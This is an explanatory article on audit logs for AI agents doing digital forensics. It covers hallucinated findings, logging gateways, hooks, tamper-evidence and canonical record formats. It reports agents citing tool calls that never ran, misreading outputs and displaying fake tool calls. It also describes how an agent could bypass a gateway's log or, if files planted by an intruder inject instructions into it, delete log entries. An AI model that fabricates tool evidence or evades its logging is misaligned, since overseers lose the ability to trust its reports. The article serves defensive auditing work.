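# Audit logs of AI agents' tool calls and the tracing of forensic findings to evidence

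## Why an AI agent's forensic findings need a record of its tool calls

Digital forensics is the examination of computers, phones and their logs to establish what happened on them, for a client such as a court or a company that wants to know how an intruder got in. An examiner seldom works on the original machine. She copies the disk bit for bit into a file called a disk image, often saves the contents of working memory, and collects whatever logs the operating system kept. Then she runs specialised programs on the copies. Each program decodes one sort of trace, called an artefact, into readable form, and she writes a report from these outputs.

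Many of the traces exist for reasons unrelated to evidence. Windows writes Prefetch files to make programs load faster, and each file also records when the program last ran, as *Behavioral Malware Classification using Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) explains. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026) reproduces decoded Prefetch examples from an intrusion. One shows that a program called Edge.exe, in a user's Downloads folder, last ran at 04:14:42 UTC on 24 September 2025. Another shows a run count of two for the Windows utility certutil.exe.

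Examiners reuse such decoders from case to case. SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gives away a large collection of them called the SIFT Workstation. According to SANS Institute's *SIFT Workstation*, Rob Lee built the collection in 2007 for a forensics class. It now includes hundreds of tools, such as Plaso for timelines and Volatility for memory captures.

### How a model comes to run forensic programs

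A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model writes a request to run a program, the software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes either another request or its answer. A tool call consists of one such request, including the tool's name and inputs, and the result.

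Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) describes a test by the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Four language models received a security alert and a summary of the network logs, and none flagged any of the malicious cases. The researchers then let the same models choose from a set of database queries, add one of their own and search the raw text. Average accuracy on the malicious cases rose to 93 percent. The test covered one attack scenario with small or older models, and the best of them called every harmless case "uncertain", so the figure is weak evidence of how well such a system would work in practice. But the models found the evidence in the logs only when they could query them, so anyone who wants to judge such a verdict needs to see the queries and what they returned.

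The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting a model to its tools. A server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The program that hosts the model fetches this list and passes it to the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the host sends it to the server, which runs the forensic program and returns the result to the model through the host. AppliedIR's *Architecture* describes Valhuntir, a forensic system built this way. Its gateway receives requests from the model's side, checks who sent them and routes them to servers for different forensic functions.

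### Protocol SIFT and its admitted hallucinations

Protocol SIFT, written by Rob T. Lee, now chief of research at SANS, lets an AI agent run the tools on the SIFT Workstation. *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, which he published as robtlee73, gives an example. An analyst asks in plain English for persistence mechanisms (changes that let an intruder's program survive a restart) from 10 February. The agent composes the long command for MFTECmd, which decodes the file table of a Windows disk, checks the registry with a second tool, lines up the timestamps and reports its findings.

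Accounts differ on how the agent connects to the forensic tools. SANS Institute's *Find Evil!* describes a framework that links agents to more than 200 tools through MCP. In *find-evil*, vinayvobbili, an outside developer who built on the framework, reports finding only Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, with an instruction file, a permissions file and five files of task guidance. If this second account is right, the basic version has no MCP server between the agent and the forensic programs to record the tool calls.

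In a live demonstration of Protocol SIFT, Lee typed "find evil" and had an analysis of a whole C drive 14 minutes and 27 seconds later. Incident responders had told him that this work can take a week or longer. These figures come from a press release, SANS Institute's *Two Words That Changed Cybersecurity* (2026), but it also says that Protocol SIFT "hallucinates more than the team would like", meaning that it produces statements with no basis in what it was working from. The audience seems to have had the same worry. According to SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*, nobody doubted that the agent could run the tools, but people doubted whether a responder could act on what it reported.

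In the system Lee describes in his essay, the model directs the work, established forensic programs generate the evidence, and rules forbid the model to summarise raw bytes directly. The system also logs each step, with the model version, the prompt, the exact tool and the raw output. Lee acknowledges that this reduces the risk but does not remove it, since the agent may still overstate its confidence or guess when it meets a format it does not know. The essay's subtitle promises "court-admissible evidence", but the more reliable source on this point is SANS Institute's own statement on the project, which describes Protocol SIFT as experimental, not validated for forensic soundness and not admissible in court.

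### What can go wrong between the tool and the report

A model writes invented claims as smoothly as true ones, so the prose gives a reader little help in telling them apart. *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation* (2023) includes an example of the crudest failure, outright invention. Asked how to tell whether a file had run on a Windows machine, and then repeatedly asked for more artefacts, ChatGPT offered links to two programs by Eric Zimmerman, who writes widely used forensic tools. Neither program was among the tools on his GitHub page, though he does publish tools with similar names. An agent that must run its tools is partly protected, because a call to a non-existent program fails, but it can still write a non-existent file name into the report afterwards.

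Misreading is probably more common. Forensic programs can return enormous outputs, and vinayvobbili describes an agent picking indicators out of a 50,000-line text dump by reading it. The agent may report a web address ending in .ru as .com, or change the last number of an IP address from 5 to 50. These are an entrant's illustrations from his own work, and he gives no counts, but the mechanism is plausible. In these examples, the tool's output was correct, and the agent introduced the error while turning it into a report.

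An agent can also read an output correctly but conclude more than it supports. In the same developer's test on a compromised machine, the list of network connections contained only internal addresses, and the agent first concluded that the intruder had no outside control server. There was such a server, but the traffic went through the company's proxy, so the server's address appeared only in the text of a PowerShell command and not in the connection list. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) likewise identifies the relationships a model infers as a particular source of error, even in a system where every artefact kept its original metadata.

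An agent can also cite a tool call that never ran. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, lists this "fabricated tool call" alongside wrong counts, wrong values, invented web sources, inferences presented as direct output, and false absence, where the tool returned results but the model reports that it found nothing. False absence deserves particular attention in forensics, because "no sign that data left the network" is often the sentence the client most wants to read. Basu inserted these errors into otherwise correct responses to build a test set, so his list covers possible failures without showing how often each occurs.

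The best evidence so far on frequency comes from *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), in which three model families wrote six reports on two Android cases. The researchers split the text into 612 separate claims and checked them against evidence that people had already reviewed.

| Verdict on the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 424 |
| Unsupported | 163 |
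| Contradicted by the evidence | 4 |
| Overstated or incomplete | 4 |
| Excluded from scoring | 17 |

Roughly a quarter of the claims had no support, even though the prompts told the models to keep to the evidence. In one of the two cases, the evidence contained no reportable facts, but the models produced findings anyway. The sample was small, at six reports, but unsupported claims outnumbered contradicted ones by about forty to one. A reviewer needs to check what evidence supports each claim, because looking only for contradictions would miss almost all of the faulty claims.

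A claim can be true even when a reviewer has no way to check its basis. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used saved runs of agents in a simulated bank, where an agent would make a transfer and cite its source by a short label such as "in-3". They gave a second model the tool log and the agent's own account, and asked it which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases, the researchers withheld the table linking labels to records, so the only proper answer was that the source could not be determined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source in 26 of these cases and was right in 22. It would have scored fairly well on accuracy alone, but all 26 answers were guesses and therefore unsupported as forensic findings.

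### Debugging traces and audit logs

Most agent software already records its runs, usually in a debugging trace, but such a trace is not enough to support a forensic finding. Developers keep it to find out why a run failed, and it serves an operator who wants the system to work and has no reason to distrust her own files. She can shorten long outputs, keep only a sample of the runs, or delete everything after a week, and the trace is still useful for debugging. Even a complete trace doesn't explain a conclusion. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that when every event is visible, reviewers still have to work out which actions and checks matter for a particular claim.

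An audit log has a different reader, a sceptical outsider such as opposing counsel or a second examiner, who must consider that the operator may have edited it afterwards. Forensic practice already expects examiners to keep notes that let someone else repeat the work. Lee's list of what each step logs would make a good trace, but his essay describes no protection of those records against later editing. Without such protection, an outsider has only the operator's word that the records are unchanged. This gap is not unique to Protocol SIFT. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of traces with any such protection. The survey selected works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so it may have missed some.

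A log is append-only if the software that writes to it can add records but cannot change or remove earlier ones. It is tamper-evident if an outsider can detect a later change, even if nothing prevented it. Tamper evidence usually relies on digests, which are short, fixed-length values that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from any amount of data. If the data changes, so does the digest. SANS publishes a 64-character digest for the SIFT Workstation, an 8.81-gigabyte download, and anyone who has the file can recompute the digest and compare. According to AppliedIR's *User Guide*, Valhuntir records the SHA-256 digest of each evidence file when the examiner registers it, and no finding can refer to a file before then. Digests can also link the records in a log if each record includes the digest of the one before it.

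Identifiers connect the report to the log. Each finding, meaning one factual claim in the report, has its own identifier. Each tool call in the log has a unique label, the call identifier, which should come from the software that carries out the calls, because a model that generated the labels could also make one up for a call that never happened. Even genuine identifiers are not enough. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid citation and a valid trace can each belong to a different claim from the one they accompany.

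### An invented case

Suppose an agent examines the disk image of a Windows computer. It makes four tool calls and reports two findings.

| Call | What the agent runs | What comes back | Finding that cites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-001 | A hash program on the disk image | The image's SHA-256 digest | None |
| c-002 | A Prefetch parser | A row for sync.exe with its last run time | F-001: "sync.exe ran at 14:02:11 UTC on 3 March 2026" |
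| c-003 | A ShimCache parser | A row for wipe.exe | F-002: "wipe.exe ran" |
| c-004 | An event log reader | Entries from the Windows event log | None |

F-001 is better supported than F-002, although the two look equally solid in the report. F-001 names a program and a time, and both appear in the row that c-002 returned. F-002 depends on ShimCache, a list that Windows keeps to run older programs correctly. On current versions of Windows, an entry there shows that the file was present on the machine, but doesn't by itself prove that anyone ran it. Treating an entry as proof of execution is an easy mistake to make. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about file execution in 2023, it included ShimCache in its list. The Windows event log can hold direct records of programs starting, if an administrator has turned that on, but F-002 does not cite c-004.

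A reviewer wants to trace a finding to its call identifier, then to the command, the output and the evidence file. For F-001, she takes the identifier c-002 from the sentence about sync.exe. Under c-002 in the log, she finds the exact command, including which image the parser worked on. In the output, she finds the row for sync.exe and reads 14:02:11. She then computes the digest of her own copy of the image and compares it with the one from c-001 to confirm that she and the agent had the same evidence. If the agent had cited c-005, she would have stopped at the second step, because the log contains no such call. For F-002, she can complete every step. The call ran, the image is the right one and the output has a row for wipe.exe, but nothing in that row records an execution.

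## Where the log is written and who can alter it

The reviewer's check of F-001 depended on the record c-002. If the agent had written that record, she would only have compared two of the agent's own statements. Software can record a tool call at several points between the model and the forensic program, and the point chosen determines how much of the call the record shows and who could change it afterwards.

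| Who keeps the record | What it shows | What it misses | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, in its own account | What the model claims it ran | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong | The model |
| The agent program, in its transcript | The conversation, including calls and their results | What a forensic program did without printing it | The user, or an agent with a shell under the same account |
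| Hooks before and after each call | The tool's name, inputs and response | Calls that ran while a hook was broken or off | Anyone who controls the hook settings or the log file |
| The MCP server, or a proxy in front of it | The request that arrived and the result that left | Calls by other routes, and what the host did with the result | Whoever runs the server or proxy |
| The operating system | Programs that ran, by whatever route | The tool call behind each program, and the text the model read | An administrator |

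### The model's account and the agent's transcript

AgentDFIR, an open-source program for investigating what AI agents did on a machine, never treats a model's text as proof that something ran. If a model claims to have run a command but the transcript contains no such call, the program labels the action "reported". If the transcript contains the tool call, the label is "observed". It becomes "corroborated" only when independent evidence from the machine or the network confirms the action. These distinctions are sound, but the description comes from the small project itself and doesn't show how accurately the program applies the labels.

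A transcript is better than the model's account because the agent program writes it, but it has weaknesses. Claude Code keeps its transcript in a file under the user's home directory. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the program writes this file with a delay, so the latest messages may be missing, and by default it deletes saved sessions after 30 days. An agent that can run shell commands under the user's account may also be able to edit the file, unless a sandbox or a permission rule prevents it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied OpenAI agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by METR and Redwood Research staff. They found displayed tool calls that were not genuine in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, from a set of about 1,300, though always on a small scale. A transcript is still worth keeping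 because it is the best record of what the model read, but a reviewer can't rely on it alone when the agent's honesty is in question.

### Hooks before and after a call

A hook is a command that the agent program runs at a fixed point in its work. Before a tool call, Claude Code can pass a hook the session ID, the working directory, the tool's name, its full inputs and an ID for the call. Afterwards, it runs one kind of hook if the call succeeded and another if it failed. Hooks also cover the built-in shell, whose commands never pass through an MCP server. If the basic version of Protocol SIFT really has no MCP server, hooks are the easiest way to add a log to it.

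But hooks are unreliable unless someone configures them carefully. If a logging script crashes, or the settings file contains the wrong path to it, Claude Code normally shows an error notice and runs the tool anyway. Recent versions let the user choose to block the call instead. That option has no effect on hooks that run in the background, and a developer may well run a logging hook that way to avoid slowing the agent down.

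Anyone who can edit a user's settings can remove or disable that user's hooks. An organisation can prevent this by installing hooks through centrally managed settings, because the user's own settings cannot disable hooks installed that way. The log can also be inaccurate if a hook rewrites a tool's inputs before the tool runs, which Anthropic allows. Hooks for the same event run in parallel, so a logging hook could record the inputs the model wrote while the tool received different ones.

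### The MCP server and the proxy

In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, described in *Tools* (2026), a tool call reaches the server as a numbered request containing the tool's name and arguments. The result contains the output and an isError flag, which shows whether the tool failed. If the agent asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a separate kind of error instead of a result. The log should include these errors too, because they show that the agent attempted a call and that nothing ran.

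Either the server or a proxy in front of it can write the log. The server starts the forensic program, so it can record the exact command and how the program ended. A proxy can record only the messages that pass between host and server, but one proxy can cover many servers, including some that the operator can't modify. The tool gateway is whichever component every tool call has to pass through.

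The protocol's own fields are a poor basis for an audit log:

- A request number only has to differ from the sender's other unanswered requests, as Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies. A client can therefore use the same number twice in one investigation, and the gateway has to create a call identifier of its own.
- The client and server report their own names and versions, and the protocol doesn't verify them. A log entry that names the agent program may only repeat what the program claimed.
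- The protocol no longer has sessions. Two requests on the same connection can belong to different investigations, so each request needs an explicit case identifier.

Requests over HTTP now include the method and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can route them without reading the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a gateway logged only those headers, the log would show that the Prefetch parser ran but not which disk image it parsed.

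MCP doesn't supply an audit log either. It recommends but doesn't require that clients log tool use for audit. Its built-in logging feature carried messages from servers to clients, but Model Context Protocol (2026) now advises new projects not to use it, and instead to write to the server's error output or use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces. The official Python toolkit already produces OpenTelemetry traces for every message (Model Context Protocol documentation), but these are only debugging traces.

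### One call through the gateway

Take c-002, the call that ran the Prefetch parser in the invented case. A careful gateway would handle it in this order:

1. The request arrives, and the gateway gives it the identifier c-002.
2. The gateway writes the identifier, the tool's name, the inputs and the time to the log. It waits until the entry is safely on disk.
3. It starts the parser.
4. It collects the parser's output and its exit status, the number a program returns when it ends (usually zero for success).
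5. It writes a second entry for c-002, with the exit status and a digest of the output.
6. It returns the output to the agent program, along with the identifier, so that the model can cite it.

If the machine loses power while the parser is running, the log contains a request for c-002 but no result, so a reviewer can see that something went wrong. If the gateway instead wrote a single entry at the end of each call, the same power cut would leave no sign that anyone had asked for the parser. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that combines the proposed action, its execution and its effects in one event. That makes an event easy to read, but an interrupted call could be missing from the log if the recorder writes the event only after the tool has finished.

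An open entry can't show how far the tool got. The parser may never have started, or it may have finished just before the power failed. The reviewer can rerun a program that only reads a disk image, but if the program changes files, she has to find out what state it left them in.

A timeout is easier to interpret, because the gateway is still running. If it stops the parser after ten minutes, it can write a result entry with the timeout as the reason and any partial output. If the client stops waiting first, the parser may still finish, and the log then holds a complete result that the model never received. A broken connection can have the same effect. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol (2026), the client has to resend the request with a new number, and the gateway should log this as a second call. The result entry therefore proves that the tool produced some output, but the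 transcript is needed to show that the output reached the model.

Some repeated requests belong to the same call. A server can reply that it needs more information, such as a user name, and the client then sends the request again with that information under a new request number. The gateway needs to link the two requests, or the log will show an abandoned call and an unexplained repeat.

The gateway also has to log the result before it returns the output to the model. If it returned the output first, a crash before the write could leave the model with an output that isn't in the log, and the agent might cite it in a finding. If the gateway can't write the first entry, perhaps because the disk is full, it should refuse to run the tool.

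### Calls that run at the same time

Agents often request several tools at once. Suppose call c-002, to the Prefetch parser, and call c-003, to the ShimCache parser, start together and c-003 finishes first. The log would hold both requests, then the result of c-003, then the result of c-002. The call identifiers show which result belongs to which request.

If two processes wrote these entries to the same file without coordinating, pieces of one entry could end up inside another. If each entry also includes the digest of the one before it, both processes might build on the same last entry, splitting the log into two branches. A single writer prevents both problems. The forensic programs still run in parallel, but they send their entries to one process, which numbers them and writes them one at a time.

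Bindschaedler and colleagues use a single writer and give each event a counter. They also allow a tag that marks calls issued together, because the order of entries alone could mislead a reviewer. If c-003 follows c-002 in the log, the reviewer might infer that the agent checked ShimCache because of something it found in Prefetch, which is impossible if the agent issued both calls together.

Larger systems can accidentally end up without a single log writer. The July 2026 revision lets any copy of a server answer any request, which Model Context Protocol (2026) presents as an advantage because the copies need no shared storage. But if each copy keeps its own log, nobody has a complete list of the calls or a reliable order for them. The operator can avoid this by putting one gateway in front of all the copies or by having every copy send its entries to the same writer.

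### How much a single record covers

A complete log may still show little about what happened if each record covers too much. Suppose the agent writes one shell command that runs a parser on 180 Prefetch files and searches the combined output for "sync.exe". The gateway logs this as one tool call, with the command and any lines the search returned, but not the full output of the 180 parser runs. If the agent misspells the file name in the search, the recorded output is empty, just as it would be if the program had never run on that machine.

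Software can't always break a shell command into its parts before the command runs. Claude Code tries to do this, including for nested commands, to check whether a hook applies. Anthropic describes this check as best-effort. When Claude Code can't determine what a command will run, it runs the hook anyway.

Scripts that the model writes are even harder to review. A script can open a disk image, read thousands of entries, discard most of them and print a single number. If the agent passes the whole script as an input, a reviewer can at least read it and rerun it. If the agent saves it as check.py and runs that file, the record may contain only the file's name, and the agent could have changed the contents since. To preserve the code that was run, the gateway would have to save a copy of the script when it ran.

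A typed function does one job, such as parsing Prefetch files, and accepts only certain inputs, such as the name of a registered image. This makes the records much clearer, because each one corresponds to one forensic operation. In MCP, a server can declare the input and output formats, and its results must then match the declared output format. If the function is also read-only, it can't be used to damage the evidence or edit the log, and a reviewer can safely repeat the call.

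The developer has to enforce the read-only property through file permissions and the function's code. A server can describe a tool's behaviour in an annotation, but the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Even with typed functions, one record may depend on another. An MCP server that keeps state between calls returns a short label, which the model includes in later calls. For example, one function might open the disk image and return "img-7", and the Prefetch parser would then receive only "img-7" as its input. A reviewer would have to look up the earlier call to find out which image this was.

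The main drawback of typed functions is that they can do only what their developers anticipated. An examiner who encounters an unfamiliar file format may need a script. A sensible compromise is to use typed functions for routine work and allow scripts in an isolated environment, where the gateway saves the script and all its output. Findings that depend on a script will take longer to review.

### Calls that bypass the gateway

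A gateway can record only the calls that reach it. Suppose an agent can use the gateway's Prefetch parser but also has an ordinary shell. It searches the disk image from the shell and finds the name sync.exe. The gateway's log doesn't record this search, and its numbering has no gap because the gateway never assigned the search a number.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their recorder protects the events it receives, and they list completeness as a non-goal. The limit matters in forensics because a selective log can mislead even if every record in it is accurate. An agent might run a search outside the gateway and find evidence of an innocent explanation, then run another through the gateway and find evidence of an intruder. The report would cite a real call with a real output, but the reviewer would not know about the first search.

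The most effective remedy is to remove the agent's other routes to the disk image. The operator can run the agent under an account that has no shell and no permission to read the image, and give that permission only to the gateway. She can test this by trying to open the image from the agent's account. This makes the agent less flexible, since it can then do only what the gateway allows.

Operating-system logs provide a separate check. On Linux, a service called auditd can record which programs run, and Sysmon does the same on Windows. AgentDFIR compares these records with the agent's transcript and marks a tool call as corroborated if the system log shows a matching program. It also looks for programs and network connections that match no tool call, so a reviewer could notice a search that bypassed the gateway. It can also compare the agent's records with a gateway's log.

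These comparisons work only if someone turned on the right logging beforehand. A tool call can be real even if the log shows no matching program start, because some typed functions read the disk image inside a server that is already running. A system log can reveal an unrecorded action, but it can't replace the gateway's record of the output, because it normally shows that the parser ran but not what it returned.

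The third remedy, remote attestation, is for an outsider who doesn't trust the operator to run the gateway honestly. The gateway runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware signs a statement that includes a digest of the gateway's code, and the outsider compares it with the digest of a published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this as future work. They note that an attacker might obtain the attestation key, or that the agent might communicate through a channel outside the protected area.

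A more basic weakness in forensic work is that attestation can show the gateway ran the expected code, but not whether the operator also analysed the evidence elsewhere. She usually has other copies of the disk image, so she could analyse one on a different computer, discard the results she didn't like and run only the favourable analysis through the gateway. The gateway's log would not reveal this. She can make the log nearly complete for the agent's tool calls by blocking routes that bypass the gateway, but outsiders still have to rely on her notes and testimony for her own work.

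For most investigations, restricting the agent's access should come first, and system logs can help check that the restriction worked. Attestation would add less and is most useful when the two sides of a dispute don't trust each other's machines.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent under investigation shouldn't control the evidence about itself. Fortuna, in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, argues that if an agent can write to its own log, someone can instruct it to suppress or falsify records. He offers no data, but the argument requires little more than the agent's write access. It applies especially to forensics, because the agent reads files that an intruder may have written. Such a file could contain instructions for the agent to delete a log entry or leave out a finding.

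The agent must have neither write access to the log nor the signing key, a secret value that the gateway uses to mark entries as its own. Write access would let the agent change or delete records, and the key would let it produce a false log with valid signatures even if it couldn't change the original file.

Developers can easily break this rule without noticing. A developer might write a hook that signs each entry with a key stored in an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit from the program that starts them. The hook inherits the variable from Claude Code, but the agent's shell commands may inherit it too, which would let the agent read the key. A safer hook sends each entry to a service on another machine, where the service holds the key and only adds entries. Even then, the agent might be able to send invented entries to the service. A separate gateway avoids this problem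 because it creates entries only for calls it handles.

The gateway should therefore run under a different account from the agent, and preferably on a different machine. If an attacker takes full control of the gateway's machine, nobody can trust the entries written after that point, though earlier ones may still be verifiable. The operator has the same power from the start, since she administers the gateway and can reach the log and the key. To detect her changes, an outsider needs something she can't alter, such as a copy of the log's latest digest taken before the changes.

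## Inputs, output digests and token counts in each record

Keeping the agent away from the log helps only if the log contains what a reviewer needs. To check F-001, she has to know which program ran on which copy of the disk, what it returned and how much of that the model received. A complete record for c-002 might look like this, with invented values and shortened digests:

| When the entry is written | Field | Value |
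|---|---|---|
| Before the parser runs | Case and call identifier | case-17, c-002 |
| | Sequence number and time | 3, 2026-03-09 10:15:02.114 UTC |
| | Tool and version | prefetch-parser 2.1, program file 7be1… |
| | Inputs from the model | image "disk-1", folder "Windows/Prefetch" |
| | Command | prefetch-parser --dir /mnt/disk-1/Windows/Prefetch --json |
| | Evidence file digest | a94c…, from c-001 |
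| After the parser ends | Sequence number and time | 4, 2026-03-09 10:15:09.870 UTC |
| | Exit status | 0, with 180 of 180 files decoded |
| | Raw output | 6,012,344 bytes, digest 51d0… |
| | Normalised raw output | digest c3e8… |
| | Delivered output | 32,870 bytes, digest e20b… |
| | Delivery rule | summary-v3, which leaves out the lists of loaded files |
| After the model's next response | Sequence number and time | 5, 2026-03-09 10:15:21.402 UTC |
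| | Model version | The exact name the provider returned |
| | Token counts | Input 4,200, then 12,600; output 150; tool result about 8,250 |

The raw output is everything the parser produced, and the delivered output is the part the gateway sent on for the model. The record needs three entries because some of this information doesn't exist yet when the gateway writes the first entry.

### Before the parser runs

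If the model miscopies a short call identifier such as c-002 as c-003, the finding points to a different real call. A miscopied long random identifier almost certainly matches no call, so a simple check would catch the mistake. Giving the model long identifiers is therefore safer, and the reporting software can print short ones that are easier to read.

Sequence numbers run through the whole log without gaps. The two entries for c-001 are numbered 1 and 2, so c-002 starts at 3. A reviewer should take the order of events from these numbers, because a computer's clock can jump backwards when it synchronises with a time server. The reviewer still needs the timestamp to compare the log with other records from the machine. The timestamp here is the time of the analysis, six days after the last run of sync.exe that the parser reported.

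A digest of the parser's program file identifies the parser more reliably than a version number does, since someone can change a program without changing its number. The gateway's own code also matters, because it builds the command and selects the output. Bindschaedler and colleagues include digests of the agent program, the code that wraps each tool and any add-on packages it loaded.

The record includes the inputs twice, once as the model wrote them and once as the command that ran. If a bug in the gateway sent the parser to the wrong image, a reviewer could notice it by comparing the two. The record should also include any setting that affects the output. For example, a parser that uses the computer's time zone instead of UTC could shift the timestamp 14:02:11 by several hours.

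The gateway copies the evidence file's digest from c-001. Hashing a 500-gigabyte image at 500 megabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, which is too long to repeat before every call. The copied digest is good evidence only if nobody could write to the image after c-001. If the agent first extracts the Prefetch files and then parses the copies, the record also needs the digests of those copies and the identifier of the call that extracted them.

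### After the parser ends

Some programs return an exit status of zero even after skipping a damaged file, so the record for c-002 includes the number of files decoded. If the parser had skipped three of the 180, the agent could not safely conclude that a program missing from the output had left no Prefetch file. The gateway should keep the parser's error messages for the same reason.

The model version and token counts come last and from a different source. An MCP gateway handles tool calls, but the agent program's requests to the model's provider don't pass through it. The agent program, or a second proxy between it and the provider, has to supply this data. The token count for c-002 is available only after the model has processed the tool's result and the provider has reported the usage. By then the gateway has already written the result entry, so the count needs its own entry.

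The token counts that the agent program reports are less trustworthy than the fields the gateway recorded itself. A reviewer can compare at least their total with the provider's bill.

### The fields in existing log formats

Forensic agents already keep parts of such a record. Mulder, an open-source agent, records each tool call and a digest of its output in an append-only log. It computes the digests with BLAKE2b instead of SHA-256, which works as long as the verifier knows which function to use.

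*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for agents in general. The August version requires twelve fields, including a random record identifier, a session identifier, the time, the agent's version and the outcome. A tool call and its response have separate records, and the response's record includes the call's identifier.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif marked his as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's page for the March version listed no stream that had adopted it. The August version expires in February 2027 unless he renews it. It differs from the March version in a mandatory field, which shows whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action.

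Other proposals are at the same early stage. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is also an individual draft, and the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July, according to *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). A developer can borrow fields from these drafts, but other software probably won't be able to read the resulting log.

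Two working loggers are designed differently. Bernstein's *Tracker audit log* describes a log of agents' changes to ticket trackers such as Jira, and lean_ctx's *audit_trail.rs* defines the record structure of a tool-call logger.

| What c-002 needs | Sharif | Bernstein | lean_ctx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Yes | Yes | No separate field |
| Inputs | Digest | Digest of the prompt | Digest |
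| Output | Digest, optional size | Digest | Token count only |
| Evidence file digest | No | No | No |
| How the call ended | One of five outcomes | Error type and message on failure | Type of event |
| Token counts | No | Input and output | Output |
| Model version | Optional | Yes | No |

None of them was designed for forensics, so it is unsurprising that they lack an evidence digest. The lack of an output digest in lean_ctx is a more general weakness, because a tool could return different text with the same number of tokens and the record would look the same.

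Sharif's format would need changes before an examiner could use it. The tool's version is optional and refers to the tool's definition, which can stay the same when the forensic program behind it changes. "Success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if the record was written before the action, but that the action worked if it was written afterwards. The two stages are easy to confuse. In Sharif's own example, a record marked as written before a screening check ran already contains the check's duration of 145 milliseconds. A forensic log should keep permission and exit status in separate fields.

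Sharif's ban on raw inputs and outputs in the records is the bigger difficulty. A reviewer who opened c-002 in his format would find a digest instead of the command and couldn't tell which image the parser had read. He allows a separate store for the raw data, linked to the log by the record identifier, and forensic work requires one.

### Canonical form

A digest depends on the exact bytes of a record, but software can write the same record in many ways. These two lines contain the same data in JSON, a common text format for named fields:

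```
{"tool":"prefetch_parser","exit":0}
{"exit": 0, "tool": "prefetch_parser"}
```

The first line is 35 bytes long. The second is 38 bytes because it has three extra spaces, and its fields are in the opposite order. A program that reads JSON gets the same two values from either line, but their SHA-256 digests differ. If the gateway hashed the first line and a database later exported the second, the log would appear to have changed even though nobody had tampered with it.

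The remedy is to agree on a single way to write each record as bytes before hashing it, called a canonical form. RFC 8785, published in 2020, defines one for JSON. It removes the spaces between fields, sorts the field names and fixes how software must write numbers and special characters. Both lines above become `{"exit":0,"tool":"prefetch_parser"}` and have the same digest. Sharif requires this form and prohibits alternatives, and Bernstein also uses it.

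Sorting the field names is not enough to meet RFC 8785, the standard for canonical JSON. AdaptiveSentience, a small project, has example code that produces "canonical JSON" with Python's standard function and sorted field names. By default, Python puts a space after each comma and colon and replaces a letter such as é with an escape code. RFC 8785 allows neither, so a verifier that followed it would reject records that a verifier using the same Python function and settings would accept.

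Large numbers can cause two libraries to compute different digests for the same record. RFC 8785 treats every number as a double-precision floating-point value, which can represent all whole numbers exactly only up to 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15. Bernstein stores the time in nanoseconds since 1970, currently about 1.8 × 10^18. At that size, neighbouring floating-point values are 256 nanoseconds apart, so one library may round the time while another keeps every digit. Writing the time as text avoids this.

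A record can't contain its own digest or signature while the software is computing it, so the format also needs a rule for handling those fields. Bernstein blanks both fields but leaves them in place when it computes the digest. Sharif removes the signature field before signing. Either rule works, but a verifier that applied the wrong one would reject every record.

Some developers prefer CBOR, a binary format that can store the same kinds of data as JSON. Its deterministic form, defined in RFC 8949, also sorts the field names and requires the shortest encoding of each number. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose it to avoid JSON's problems with floating-point numbers, field order and Unicode. They somewhat overstate the difference, since RFC 8785 already fixes the field order and number format in JSON, and neither specification converts the two Unicode representations of é to a single form.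 This is correct for a forensic log, which should preserve a file name exactly as the disk stored it.

CBOR has the advantage of storing whole numbers of up to 64 bits exactly and holding arbitrary bytes. Linux allows file names that are not valid text, which a JSON log has to convert into some text code first. But a person needs a decoder to read CBOR, whereas opposing counsel can open a JSON log in any text editor. The choice of format also affects which signature tools fit. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes agent records in a signed format based on CBOR.

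For most forensic logs, RFC 8785 is probably the better choice if the developer writes large numbers as text and encodes unusual file names. Sharif estimates that putting a typical record into this form takes only about 0.1 milliseconds and hashing it about 0.01, though he doesn't describe the test. Whatever the format, the operator should also keep the exact bytes that the gateway hashed. If two programs later compute different digests for a record, a reviewer can use those bytes to find out whether someone changed the record or one program only wrote it differently.

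### Separate digests for the raw and delivered output

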